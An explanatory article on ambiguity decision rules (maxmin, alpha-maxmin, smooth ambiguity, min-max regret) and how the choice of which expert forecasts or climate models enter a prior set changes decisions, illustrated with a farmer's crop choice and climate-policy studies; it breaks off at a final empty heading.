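# Choosing Which Rival Models and Expert Camps Enter a Set of Priors

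## The set of priors and the decision rules that use it

In decision theory, a prior is a probability distribution over the outcomes that matter for a choice. In standard theory, each decision maker has exactly one. A set of priors contains several, such as one from each expert in a group that disagrees, and some decision rules use the whole set instead of averaging it into a single distribution. Economists have developed most of these rules since the 1980s. They suit problems on which qualified people give different probabilities, such as how far the planet will warm, how hard the ground under a dam may shake, or how dangerous advanced AI will be. Uncertainty about which probabilities are right is called ambiguity, as distinct from risk, where the probabilities are known.

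Under these rules, the decision can depend on which experts or models are in the set, so someone has to choose which ones to include.

### A farmer with three forecasts

A farmer must plant maize or sorghum before knowing whether the season will be dry or wet. *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2017) lays out the standard vocabulary for policy analysts. In this vocabulary, "dry" and "wet" are states, and each crop is an act, which assigns an outcome to every state. Maize gives the farmer 100 units of utility in a wet season and 0 in a dry one. Sorghum gives 60 in a wet season and 70 in a dry one, because drought pushes up its price. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the farmer and already accounts for any dislike of risk.

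To get an act's expected utility, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up. With a 10 percent chance of drought, maize is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. The farmer has asked three experts:

| | Chance of a dry season | Expected utility of maize | Expected utility of sorghum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 90 | 61 |
| Expert B | 20% | 80 | 62 |
| Expert C | 50% | 50 | 65 |

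A farmer who trusts the three forecasts equally could average them to about 27 percent and plant maize, which then beats sorghum by 73.3 to 62.7. But someone given only the 27 percent can't tell whether it came from conflicting forecasts or from a century of rainfall records. This is Heal and Millner's main argument for keeping the priors separate. They admit a drawback, which is that the rules below can violate the "sure-thing principle", a condition in Leonard Savage's classic theory that a comparison of two acts should ignore every state in which both give the same outcome. Some eminent theorists find this unacceptable, and Heal and Millner think reasonable people can disagree about it.

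### Four rules

Write P for the prior set, p for a prior in it, and E_p[u(f)] for the expected utility of option f under p.

**Maxmin** values each option at its lowest expected utility across the set:

V(f) = min over p in P of E_p[u(f)]

Maize scores 50 and sorghum 61, so the farmer plants sorghum. An option's binding prior is the one that determines its score. Maize's binding prior is C's forecast, while sorghum's is A's, because sorghum does worse when the rains come. The comparison of 50 with 61 therefore doesn't reflect any single expert's view of the season.

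**Alpha-maxmin** mixes the worst case with the best, using a weight α between 0 and 1:

V(f) = α × min over p in P of E_p[u(f)] + (1 − α) × max over p in P of E_p[u(f)]

At α = 3/4, maize scores 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 90 = 60 and sorghum scores 0.75 × 61 + 0.25 × 65 = 62, so sorghum narrowly wins again. Maize wins once α falls below about 0.69. Applied economists have long liked this rule for its simplicity, but it had no general set of axioms in the standard framework until *Strength of preference over complementary pairs axiomatizes alpha-MEU preferences* (Hartmann, 2023) provided one, which covers every α except one half.

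The **smooth ambiguity rule** comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. The decision maker puts second-order weights μ(p) on the priors themselves, passes each prior's expected utility through an increasing function φ, and averages:

V(f) = sum over p in P of μ(p) × φ(E_p[u(f)])

If φ is a straight line, this is the ordinary average. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as utility rises, a loss in expected utility under one prior lowers the average more than an equal gain under another raises it. If each expert has a weight of one third and φ(x) = −e^(−x/10), the average is −0.00240 for maize and −0.00193 for sorghum. These correspond to utilities of 60.3 and 62.5, so the farmer plants sorghum. With the gentler curve φ(x) = −e^(−x/20), the utilities are 65.8 for maize and 62.6 for sorghum, so the farmer plants maize.

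Heal and Millner show that when the decision maker considers a small adjustment to a plan, each prior counts in proportion to μ(p) × φ′(E_p[u(f)]), where φ′ is the slope of φ. For a farmer adjusting a maize plan under the steeper curve, C's forecast carries about 94 percent of the weight, although its initial weight was one third. As φ becomes more sharply curved, the rule converges on maxmin. At that limit, a prior with a weight of one thousandth counts as fully as one with a weight of one third, and only priors with a weight of exactly zero are excluded.

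**Min-max regret** compares the options within each prior. The regret of an option under p is the gap between the best available expected utility and its own, and the farmer takes the option whose largest regret is smallest:

R(f) = max over p in P of (max over g of E_p[u(g)] − E_p[u(f)])

Planting maize is the best choice under A and B, but falls 15 short of the best choice under C. Planting sorghum falls short by 29 under A and 18 under B, and is the best choice under C. R is the largest shortfall for each crop, 15 for maize and 29 for sorghum, so maize is the better choice by this rule.

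A drawback of minimizing the largest regret is that adding an option the farmer won't choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose a third crop comes on the market, worth 200 in a dry season and nothing in a wet one. By C's forecast it is worth 100, which raises the largest regret of maize to 50 and that of sorghum to 35. The new crop's own regret is 70 by A's forecast, so the farmer doesn't plant it but switches from maize to sorghum.

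### Mixtures of members add nothing to maxmin

Suppose a fourth expert puts the chance of drought at 30 percent, an even mixture of A's 10 and C's 50. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so this expert values each crop halfway between A's and C's valuations, at 70 for maize and 63 for sorghum. A mixture's value is never below the lowest of the values it mixes, so adding the expert doesn't change the minimum for either crop. The same holds for any mixture of members, so maxmin gives the same answer for a set and for its convex hull, which is the set together with all mixtures of its members.

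Alpha-maxmin also has this property, because the maximum, too, occurs at an unmixed member. Min-max regret has it as well, but the smooth rule does not. If the farmer drops B and splits the weight evenly between A and C, the value of maize under the steeper curve falls from 60.3 to 56.7, even though B's 20 percent lies well inside the others' range.

With only two states, any forecast within the range of the others is a mixture of them, but with three or more it may not be, and someone building a set could wrongly drop it as redundant. Suppose a season can be dry, average or wet. One expert gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, another gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and a newcomer gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Each of the newcomer's probabilities lies within the range set by the first two experts. For a crop worth 50 in a dry season, 100 in an average one and 0 in a wet one, both earlier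 forecasts give an expected value of 40. The newcomer's forecast gives 30, so it becomes the binding prior.

### The set as a summary of choices

*Maxmin expected utility with a non-unique prior* (1989), the paper that made maxmin respectable, derives P from a person's preferences among acts rather than from experts. In it, Gilboa and Schmeidler imposed conditions on those preferences. Most are routine, such as transitivity, but two are distinctive. "Certainty-independence" requires a preference between two acts to stay the same when the person blends both, in the same proportion, with an act that gives the same outcome in every state. "Uncertainty aversion" requires a person who is indifferent between two acts to like a blend of them at least as much as either, since the blend may hedge. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences meet the conditions exactly when some utility function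 and some closed, convex set of priors reproduce them by the maxmin formula. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent among all acts.

On this reading, P summarises how a person chooses, combining what they know with how they feel about not knowing. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, point out that Gilboa and Schmeidler's model does not include the decision maker's information, and they build one that does. In their model, the decision maker receives a set of probabilities and applies maxmin to a selection from it. In a special case, the selection is the original set shrunk toward its centre, by an amount that measures dislike of imprecision.

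If the farmer's range of 10 to 50 percent is shrunk halfway to its centre, it becomes 20 to 40 percent, and the farmer values maize at 60 and sorghum at 62. An observer who saw only the farmer's choices and assumed the farmer followed maxmin would infer a set running from 20 to 40 percent. The observer might wrongly conclude that the farmer had never heard of C, but the farmer did listen to C and was less cautious than a maxmin decision maker would be.

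Siniscalchi's *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors* (2005) examines how much choices can reveal about a set of priors. It calls a prior "plausible" if, within some group of acts, the person chooses by ordinary expected utility and only that prior accounts for the choices. The paper's example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. The person choosing is a maxmin chooser whose set of priors fixes the probability of red at 1/3 and lets that of green range from 1/6 to 1/2. This person evaluates an act with green at 1/2 and blue at 1/6 if it pays at least as well on blue as on green, and swaps the two numbers if green pays better. These two distributions are the only plausible priors.

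Siniscalchi proved that when a maxmin chooser's set is the convex hull of finitely many priors, the plausible priors are exactly the corners of the hull. In the farmer's case, these are A's forecast and C's, so expert B's forecast has no effect on a maxmin farmer's choices.

Choices also don't identify the decision rule. The person at Ellsberg's urn makes the same choices as someone who uses alpha-maxmin with α = 3/4 and lets the probability of green range from 0 to 2/3. Likewise, the farmer who uses maxmin over 10 to 50 percent gets the same scores as one who uses alpha-maxmin with α = 5/6 over 0 to 60 percent: maize gets 5/6 × 40 + 1/6 × 100 = 50, and sorghum gets 5/6 × 60 + 1/6 × 66 = 61. The great merit of Siniscalchi's method is that it returns the same plausible priors for both farmers, 10 and 50 percent. But the second farmer may have consulted only two experts, one who said 0 and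 one who said 60, so a plausible prior in this sense can be a forecast that nobody made. The method also excludes the smooth rule, because choices made under that rule generally violate certainty-independence.

Two farmers who have always chosen alike can choose differently once news arrives, as Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021) show in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*. In their example, there are three states, and an alpha-maxmin chooser and a maxmin chooser make the same choices despite having different sets of priors. Both value a bet that pays 100 in state 1 at 33.3. Both then learn that state 3 has not occurred, and each updates every prior in the set by Bayes' rule. The alpha-maxmin chooser now values the bet at 44.2 and the maxmin chooser at 50. An observer could not have worked out from their earlier choices which set to update.

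Nehring (2016) concludes that theorems of this kind redescribe behaviour compactly, and that nothing behind that behaviour can be formally inferred from the behaviour alone.

### The set as a list somebody compiled

People who advise on policy use the same formulas with a different kind of set, one that exists before anybody makes a choice. Heal and Millner plot twenty published distributions for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The distributions differ mainly because the modelling groups use different climate models, and partly because they use different data and statistical methods. In Heal and Millner's framework, each model supplies one prior, and the analyst adds second-order weights by judgement.

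The question of which priors to include arises only when the set is built from a list of distributions. If the list has twenty, one can argue from evidence about whether to add another or remove one. When the set is inferred from someone's choices, an observer may think the choices foolish, but there are no candidate distributions to accept or reject.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms do not determine what belongs on the list either. They constrain only how a person uses a set of priors. Their theorem holds in both directions, so every closed, convex set generates choices that satisfy the axioms. A farmer who heeds all three experts satisfies them, as does one who heeds only C or one who adds an astrologer. Klibanoff and colleagues take the priors to be those the decision maker thinks relevant, but offer no test of relevance. Gajdos and colleagues include information in their model but say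 they have no theory of how it arises. Even a decision rule that allows for every model on the list being wrong needs a list to start from.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) comes closest to joining the two readings. It separates the choices a person can justify to others from the choices the person finally makes. A choice is justifiable when every prior in the set supports it. Choosing maize over sorghum fails that test because C does not support it, and choosing sorghum over maize fails too, but the farmer still has to plant something. The paper shows that maxmin over the same set follows if the person is cautious enough to take a sure thing unless every prior supports the uncertain option. Without that caution, the final choice may be based on a smaller set of priors than the one used for justification.

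They concede that maxmin looks extreme when the set represents hard evidence, and a compiled list is usually meant to represent something like that. The standard for entry must then come from outside the decision rule, from some view about what makes a forecast worth considering. This standard affects what the farmer plants, because maxmin selects sorghum if C is on the list, but every remaining expert recommends maize if C is left off.

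## How one added or removed model changes the choice

Expert C's forecast determines what a maxmin farmer plants, but under other rules, adding a mild forecast or a second copy of an existing one can change the crop. Suppose the farmer keeps A, B and C, who put the chance of a dry season at 10, 20 and 50 percent, and then hears from one more expert. The table below gives the scores of maize and sorghum in brackets, in that order. The plain average and the smooth rule both weight every forecast equally, and the smooth rule uses the steeper curve, φ(x) = −e^(−x/10). Under min-max regret, the farmer plants the crop with the lower score.

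| Newcomer's chance of a dry season | Maxmin | Min-max regret | Plain average | Smooth rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | Sorghum (50, 61) | Maize (15, 29) | Maize (73.3, 62.7) | Sorghum (60.3, 62.5) |
| 80% | Sorghum (20, 61) | Sorghum (48, 29) | Sorghum (60, 64) | Sorghum (33.3, 63.6) |
| 30% | Sorghum (50, 61) | Maize (15, 29) | Maize (72.5, 62.8) | Sorghum (62.0, 62.6) |
| 5% | Sorghum (50, 60.5) | Maize (15, 34.5) | Maize (78.8, 62.1) | Maize (63.1, 62.0) |
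| 20%, a copy of B | Sorghum (50, 61) | Maize (15, 29) | Maize (75, 62.5) | Maize (62.7, 62.4) |

An extra prior can lower an option's maxmin score but never raise it, so it changes the choice only if it becomes binding for the leading option and lowers that option's score below the runner-up's. The forecast of 80 percent becomes binding for maize, which was already losing. No added forecast could change the choice from sorghum, because sorghum is worth at least 60 whatever the chance of drought, and C already limits maize's score to 50. Removing a prior can raise a score but never lower it, which is why maize wins once C is gone.

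Under min-max regret, both the highest and lowest drought forecasts in the set can affect the choice. With an 80 percent chance of drought, maize would fall 48 points short of the best crop, so the farmer switches to sorghum. The 5 percent forecast favors maize because it raises sorghum's largest regret from 29 to 34.5. Under maxmin, the same forecast lowers sorghum's score by only half a point.

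Every forecast counts under the average and the smooth rule, because adding one reduces the weight on the others. A second copy of B's forecast adds no information, yet it cuts C's weight from a third to a quarter and changes the choice under the smooth rule from sorghum to maize. Adding the 30 percent forecast instead cuts C's weight by the same amount, but that forecast is less favorable to maize than B's, so sorghum stays slightly ahead.

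Whether a forecast is extreme or benign depends on the crop, since rain helps maize and hurts this farmer's sorghum. This is often simpler in climate policy, where a model that predicts little warming is good news under every policy.

### A climate-denial module beside DICE, PAGE and FUND

Rezai and van der Ploeg (2017), in *Climate Policies under Climate Model Uncertainty*, applied a version of this exercise to a real dispute. They started with DICE, PAGE and FUND, the three integrated assessment models that economists use most, each of which joins a model of the economy to a simple model of the climate. They took the climate module out of each and attached it to the same model of economic growth, so that any difference in the results came from the climate side. Then they added a fourth module, DENIAL, in which the temperature stays at 0.88°C above its preindustrial level however much fossil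 fuel people burn.

They admitted DENIAL because President Trump and many others hold the view, and they think policymakers must therefore take account of it. They describe it as contrary to the main body of scientific evidence, but they say it is irrelevant whether the sceptics are correct or whether fossil fuel interests have captured them. This standard depends on who holds a view rather than on the evidence for it, so it would admit any view with enough adherents.

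Each module has its own best policy. The DICE policy starts with a carbon price of $76 per tonne of carbon and ends fossil fuel use in 2045. The FUND policy starts at $51 and ends it in 2054, and the PAGE policy starts at $47 and ends it in 2056. The DENIAL policy has no carbon price, and fossil fuel use lasts until 2082. It still subsidizes renewable energy because producers get better at making it with practice. Business as usual has neither a carbon price nor a subsidy.

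Rezai and van der Ploeg then asked how each policy would do if a different module turned out to be true. Their welfare figures, in units of utility, are:

| True module | DICE policy | PAGE policy | FUND policy | DENIAL policy | Business as usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 729.134 | 729.080 | 729.095 | 728.518 | 724.207 |
| PAGE | 729.345 | 729.387 | 729.385 | 729.202 | 727.693 |
| FUND | 729.394 | 729.425 | 729.426 | 729.186 | 726.980 |
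| DENIAL | 729.712 | 729.853 | 729.837 | 729.985 | 729.451 |

Maxmin picks the DICE policy, whose lowest figure is 729.134. The DICE module supplies the lowest figure in every column, so it is the binding prior for every policy. DENIAL supplies the highest figure in every column, so adding or removing it doesn't change the minimums. Removing PAGE and FUND as well wouldn't change the choice. If only DICE were removed, maxmin would pick the PAGE policy by a very small margin.

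The regrets follow by subtracting each figure from the best one in its row:

| True module | DICE policy | PAGE policy | FUND policy | DENIAL policy | Business as usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 0 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.616 | 4.927 |
| PAGE | 0.042 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.185 | 1.694 |
| FUND | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.240 | 2.446 |
| DENIAL | 0.273 | 0.132 | 0.148 | 0 | 0.534 |
| Largest, all four modules | 0.273 | 0.132 | 0.148 | 0.616 | 4.927 |
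| Largest, without DENIAL | 0.042 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.616 | 4.927 |

Adding DENIAL to the set moves the min-max regret choice from the FUND policy to the PAGE policy. If people do not cause warming, a carbon price is a pure cost, and the PAGE policy has the lowest carbon price of the three that have one. The DENIAL policy is far from being chosen because its regret is 0.616 if the DICE module is true.

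The move from the FUND policy to the PAGE policy lowers the opening carbon price by $4. By the same table, removing PAGE from the original three modules would change the price more. The DICE policy's largest regret would fall from 0.042 to 0.032, below the FUND policy's 0.039, so the rule would choose the DICE policy and the opening price would rise by $25. For this rule, then, including a module in which the problem does not exist matters less than including one of two mainstream modules that nearly agree.

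Alpha-maxmin is more sensitive to DENIAL because DENIAL is the best case for every policy. Rezai and van der Ploeg report that an even split between worst case and best case favours the PAGE policy, with FUND's very close behind. They don't report a result for the three modules without DENIAL, but their table implies that an even split would then favour the DICE policy. Including DENIAL therefore lowers the opening price from $76 to $47 with an even split. The DICE policy wins only if the weight on the worst case is above about 0.76 with DENIAL in the set, compared with about 0.45 without it.

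The DICE module is the most pessimistic of the three, even though its climate sensitivity of 2.9°C is slightly lower than the 3°C of FUND and PAGE. It produces the most warming largely because Rezai and van der Ploeg, to make the modules comparable, set emissions of methane and other greenhouse gases to zero in FUND and PAGE, which model them explicitly. They kept DICE's fixed allowance for such gases. They expect that restoring the missing gases would bring the PAGE and FUND policies into line with DICE's. They also call their choice of modules somewhat arbitrary and present the numbers as an illustration. Still, DICE determines the maxmin choice largely because of this adjustment, and anyone who prepares models for a common comparison has to make similar decisions.

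### How many copies it takes

The averages below are new calculations from Rezai and van der Ploeg's welfare table, with equal weight on every entry in the list. Rezai and van der Ploeg do not average across their modules.

| Modules in the list | DICE policy | PAGE policy | FUND policy | DENIAL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, PAGE, FUND | 729.291 | 729.297 | 729.302 | 728.969 |
| The same, with DICE entered twice | 729.252 | 729.243 | 729.250 | 728.856 |
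| DICE, PAGE, FUND and DENIAL | 729.396 | 729.436 | 729.436 | 729.223 |
| The same, with DENIAL entered eight times | 729.597 | 729.701 | 729.691 | 729.708 |

With three modules, the FUND policy is best. Adding one entry for DENIAL makes the PAGE policy equally good, to within rounding. Further entries for DENIAL add no information about the climate, but they increase its weight. With seven DENIAL entries in total, the PAGE policy is still ahead, but with eight, the best of the four policies is the one without a carbon price. DENIAL then has eight of the eleven entries, or 73 percent of the weight, just above the tipping point of about 71 percent.

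Adding a second copy of DICE is enough to move the choice from the FUND policy to the DICE policy, because the two policies are nearly tied under equal weights. Copies are most likely to change the choice when the options are close, which is also when the choice matters least, as measured by the models in the list.

The smooth rule again lies between the average and maxmin. If φ(x) = −e^(−x), with x in the table's units of utility, DENIAL needs 20 entries for its policy to win. If φ(x) = −e^(−x/0.1), it needs about 850,000, and under maxmin its policy does not win however many entries it has.

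Lists of models in real assessments contain near-copies. For its Sixth Assessment Report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, used a database of emissions scenarios that research teams submitted voluntarily. According to CICERO, a climate research centre in Oslo, more than 50 models contributed, but four of them produced two thirds of the scenarios, and about half of the scenarios came from a single study. Sognnæs and Peters (2025), in *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings*, found that the model with the most scenarios considerably influenced several of the report's key findings, including the size of the emissions cuts by 2030. Statisticians have corrections for related models, but a plain count of scenarios doesn't include them.

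### Thirty-one climate models

Rezai and van der Ploeg used three serious climate modules, while Römer, Huang and Römer (2025) used 31 in *Using CMIP6 temperature emulators for optimal climate policy under model uncertainty*. CMIP6 is a project in which modelling groups around the world run their large climate models on the same scenarios. Those models are too slow to run inside an economic optimization, so Römer and colleagues fitted a fast approximation to each one's temperature response and connected all 31 approximations to an economic model based on DICE.

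The best date to end all industrial carbon dioxide emissions ranges from 2050 to 2120, depending on which model is used. A planner who weights the models equally and maximizes expected utility chooses 2075, even though full mitigation by then is optimal under only about 30 percent of the models when each is used alone. This can happen because the planner averages the welfare consequences of each policy across the models, not the models' best dates, and the losses are large in the models that project the most warming.

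Römer and colleagues then made the planner cautious. Their planner starts from weights π*(θ) on the models θ, computes the welfare V(θ) of a policy under each, and shifts the weights toward the models in which the policy does badly:

π(θ) is proportional to π*(θ) × e^(−V(θ)/κ)

A smaller κ means more caution. The resulting rule ranks policies exactly as the smooth rule does with φ(x) = −e^(−x/κ), so κ has the same role as the 10 in the farmer example. With κ = 5, the most cautious setting tested, the planner reaches full mitigation in 2060, fifteen years earlier than without the added caution.

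These results start from equal weights. Römer and colleagues also tried starting weights that depend on how well each model reproduces the temperatures measured from 1900 to 2014. They made each model's weight inversely proportional to the square of its summed squared errors, so doubling that sum cuts the weight to a quarter. The hottest models fit the past poorly and lose most of their influence, so caution has much less effect. It still brings mitigation forward strongly at κ = 5, but changes little at κ = 10 and κ = 15.

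The effect of changing the weights depends on the planner's decision rule. If the planner simply maximizes expected utility, switching from equal weights to past-fit weights changes the policy only a little. The large differences appear when the planner uses a cautious rule that emphasizes bad cases and the hot models still carry full weight.

Römer and colleagues keep all 31 models in the set under both schemes because the climate is chaotic, and the same emissions could have produced many temperature histories besides the one recorded. A model may therefore miss the actual record and still be a sound guide to what could happen next. Climate scientists dispute how far this defence applies to the hottest models, and Römer and colleagues take no side on which weights are better.

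The main runs use a damage function, the link from warming to economic loss, with a coefficient of 0.0074. The appendix reports that with the value of 0.0024 from recent versions of DICE, none of the 31 models calls for full mitigation before 2090. Changing this one economic equation therefore postpones the earliest date by at least forty years. A planner who selects climate models carefully but uses a single damage function without considering others has overlooked the more consequential choice about what to include.

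### Which members drive the choice in larger sets

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) varied the damage function in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They built 100 model structures by combining published components: five accounts of future population, growth and emissions, two climate models, five damage functions, and alternative assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions. Each structure served both as a way the world might be and as the source of a candidate policy, the best one for that structure.

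Min-max regret selects a policy that reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. When Rennels and colleagues gave all 100 structures equal weight and maximized expected welfare, the selected policy reached net zero nearly thirty years later. Min-max regret leads to the earlier date because emitting too much can cause far more regret than emitting too little. When cumulative emissions are about 500 billion tonnes of carbon above the ideal, the largest regret is about fifteen times the largest regret when they are the same amount below it.

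Much of that asymmetry comes from one kind of damage function. In four of the five, a hot year reduces output in that year. In the fifth, from a 2015 paper by Burke and colleagues, warming slows economic growth, so the losses persist and compound. Structures with this function account for most of the highest regrets. Economists have not settled whether warming affects growth in this way, and the case for the 2050 date depends heavily on including the function at full strength. Rennels and colleagues say that work on the set of plausible damage functions and socioeconomic futures would probably affect their results most.

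Rennels and colleagues also ranked the 100 policies by average regret instead of largest regret, and the top policy again reaches zero in 2050. That is hard to reconcile with the later date under equal weights. If regret is simply the difference in welfare, the policy with the lowest average regret must also have the highest average welfare, because the best attainable welfare in each structure is fixed. But they optimized the equal-weights policy separately, and it was not among the 100 candidates. Some of the thirty-year gap may therefore come from which policies were candidates, or from the units used to measure regret, rather than from aversion to regret.

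A set can also contain rival values. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, paired six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent a year. The discount rate determines how much a future loss counts today, and people disagree about it partly because they disagree about how much the present owes to later generations. They argue that min-max regret is a fair way to treat the people who hold these different rates, since it limits the largest loss that any group suffers by its own standard.

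In all nine combinations of abatement costs and climate damages tested, the rule chose a policy designed for a 2 percent discount rate and for one of the three climate models that project the most warming per tonne of carbon. The three milder models may still have affected the choice by determining the regret of the more ambitious policies, as DENIAL did in Rezai and van der Ploeg's study.

The lowest of the seven rates is 1 percent, partly for a technical reason. Economists have also debated a rate of zero, but the optimization has no solution there, so DeCanio and colleagues used 1 percent as an approximation. In their illustrative case, doing nothing about emissions costs 0.79 percent of the present value of future world output at a 5 percent rate and 42 percent at a 1 percent rate. A rule based on the largest regret will therefore be sensitive to the lowest rate included.

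### When costly mitigation is the bad case

In all these studies, caution meant cutting emissions faster because the bad cases were hot climates or heavy damages. Adding a model with a high estimate of the cost of cutting emissions moves a cautious rule toward slower cuts.

Drouet, Bosetti and Tavoni (2015), in *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report*, built a framework that allows for both kinds of pessimism. The planner chooses a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world will emit from 2010 to 2100. Drouet and colleagues sorted the evidence that the IPCC had reviewed into two classes for the cost of mitigation, two for the climate and three for damages. The twelve combinations of these classes form the set. Under their version of maxmin, the planner averages over outcomes within each combination and then judges a budget by the combination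 with the worst average.

Which combination is worst depends on the budget. Under a strict budget of 1,000 billion tonnes, warming stays moderate and the average outcome depends mainly on mitigation costs. Under a budget of 5,000 billion tonnes, mitigation is cheap and the damage function matters most. Over the range of preferences tested, maxmin led to much stricter budgets than equal weighting, mainly because of disagreement about damages. Equal weighting never led to a budget compatible with keeping warming to 2°C.

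Sorting models into classes also changes the effect of duplicating one. A duplicate that enters as a separate member doesn't change the maxmin score. But Drouet and colleagues estimated the cost distribution for each class by pooling its scenarios and weighting them equally, so a team that submits many scenarios shifts the distribution for its whole class, and therefore the maxmin score.

A later carbon-budget study tested the effect of removing a model with high cost estimates. It uses the vocabulary of *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020), which extends maxmin to a decision maker who works with "structured models". Each structured model has a substantive rationale, but the decision maker regards all of them as simplifications and therefore wrong to some degree. In the carbon-budget study, the structured models are trained on scenarios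 from integrated assessment models. One of these is AIM, the Asia-Pacific Integrated Model, whose estimates of mitigation costs are well above the others'.

When the researchers removed the members based on AIM, plain expected utility consistently gave the least strict targets at discount rates from 1 to 5 percent. Uncertainty about models no longer made the planner wary of spending on mitigation, so every form of caution favored deeper emissions cuts. With AIM in the set, that ordering is not reliable, because the fear of very expensive mitigation can outweigh the fear of damages. Without AIM, the planner also faced a real trade-off between mitigation costs and climate damages only at higher discount rates. With or without AIM, the target became stricter the more the planner worried that all the models were wrong.

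## Listing the candidates and testing them for admission

Anyone who knows that dropping expert C would change which crop is chosen can steer the choice by finding fault with C. A simple safeguard is to fix the question, the list of candidates and the admission test before working out what each candidate implies for the decision.

### Fixing the question and the list

A list of candidates needs a decision, an outcome and a date. *Setting Environmental Policy When Experts Disagree* (Athanassoglou and Bosetti, 2014) considers how much the European Union should spend on solar energy research. The EU could keep its five-year budget of about $165 million, raise it by half or double it. The outcome was the cost of solar electricity in 2030. Sixteen European experts gave probabilities for that cost under each budget, since more research should make solar power cheaper. When the choice can affect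 the outcome, as it can here, each candidate has to supply a forecast for every option. The farmer needs only one forecast from each expert, because planting maize doesn't affect the rain.

Fixing the outcome also shows which disagreements matter. In the economic model that Athanassoglou and Bosetti used, solar power is worth about $112 billion to the EU at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, about $29 billion at 6 cents, and nothing above 8 cents. An expert who is sure of 12 cents and one who is sure of 20 therefore count as the same candidate for this decision, since solar power is worth nothing at either price.

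The next step is to list the candidates without looking at their forecasts. *Cooke's Classical Model* (de Nooy, 2025) lists publication records, experience and earlier work on similar studies among its criteria for recruiting experts, and an analyst can check all of these without knowing what an expert predicts. These criteria don't guarantee variety, since an analyst who recruits from one journal or institute may end up with a single camp. It helps to write down every known camp first and then look for a qualified member of each, including the camps that seem likely to fail the test.

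Each candidate must then become a probability distribution over the same outcomes. If a model produces only one best estimate, somebody has to add a spread around it, and that person's judgment becomes part of the candidate. In the solar survey, each expert generally gave three to six points on a curve showing the chance that the cost would fall below various levels, and Athanassoglou and Bosetti joined the points with straight lines.

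Some candidates won't fit this form. Two of the sixteen solar experts gave answers that broke the laws of probability. At some point, each rated the cost as less likely to fall below a higher figure than below a lower one. Athanassoglou and Bosetti dropped both and analyzed the other fourteen. But someone can know a great deal about solar cells and still fill in a probability form badly, so this step is already an admission test, and it partly tests skill with probabilities instead of knowledge of solar cells. Other candidates may offer only a range, or reject the question. The analyst should go back to these people where possible, and otherwise record who dropped out, why, and whether they leaned toward high or low costs, so that readers can tell whether the form removed one side of the argument.

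### A threshold of reliability

In 1982 the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed that a decision maker start with every probability distribution their knowledge doesn't rule out, rank these by the quality of the evidence behind them, and drop any that fall below a threshold of reliability. The decision maker then applies maxmin to the set that remains. Someone who knows nothing keeps every distribution and so judges each option by its worst outcome, while someone with full information keeps only one and maximizes expected utility.

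Suppose A's drought forecast is based on a century of rainfall records, B's on thirty years of records, and C's on a new theory of ocean currents. A farmer with a low threshold for admission keeps all three and plants sorghum, while one with a higher threshold drops C and plants maize.

Weirich explains in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules* that the threshold depends not only on the evidence but also on how much "epistemic risk" a person will accept, meaning the risk of excluding the correct distribution. The more of this risk people accept, the higher they set the threshold. Two farmers may agree about the evidence for C's theory but disagree about admitting C because one accepts more epistemic risk. Anyone who saw only their final lists would think they disagreed about the evidence.

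Gärdenfors and Sahlin never define reliability precisely, but Weirich notes that they encourage readers to think of it as the likelihood that a distribution is the correct one. Levi (1982), in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, replied that this leads to a contradiction. Miss Julie, the spectator in Gärdenfors and Sahlin's tennis examples, can't decide whether player 1 has a 90 percent or a 10 percent probability of winning. Suppose she thinks each figure equally likely to be correct. By the laws of probability, her own probability that player 1 wins is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50 percent, which contradicts her having ruled out every figure except 90 and 10. The same contradiction arises however she divides her confidence between the two figures, as long as she gives some to each, and adding probabilities about those probabilities only postpones it.

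Levi's solution is to separate two meanings of "probability". A chance is a feature of the world, such as player 1's tendency to beat player 2 under given conditions. Claims about chances are true or false, and evidence can support them. A degree of belief is a number that a person uses to calculate expected utility. In Levi's view, it can be permissible or impermissible but never true. People therefore can't rank degrees of belief by how likely they are to be correct, and they don't risk an error by dropping one.

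Weirich reads Gärdenfors and Sahlin as meaning objective probabilities. If so, much of the disagreement goes away, but their threshold then applies only to candidates that make claims about chances, such as "One season in ten is dry here." When someone puts the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI at 10 percent, it is much less clear which chance they are describing. Levi would still let a decision maker use that number, but not because it passed a test of reliability.

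Levi also proposes a different use for the set. An option is "E-admissible" if it has the highest expected utility under at least one permissible distribution, and the decision maker picks the E-admissible option with the best worst case. For the farmer, maize is best under A and B, and sorghum is best under C, so both are E-admissible. Sorghum wins because it never pays less than 60, while maize can pay nothing. If the farmer drops C, only maize is E-admissible, so the farmer picks it despite its worst case. C is still decisive, but unlike under maxmin, the reason is that only C's forecast makes sorghum the best crop. C matters for the same reason under an older rule from the statistician I. J. Good, which Weirich explores. Under that rule, any option that is best under some member of the set is a rational choice.

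### Fit with past data

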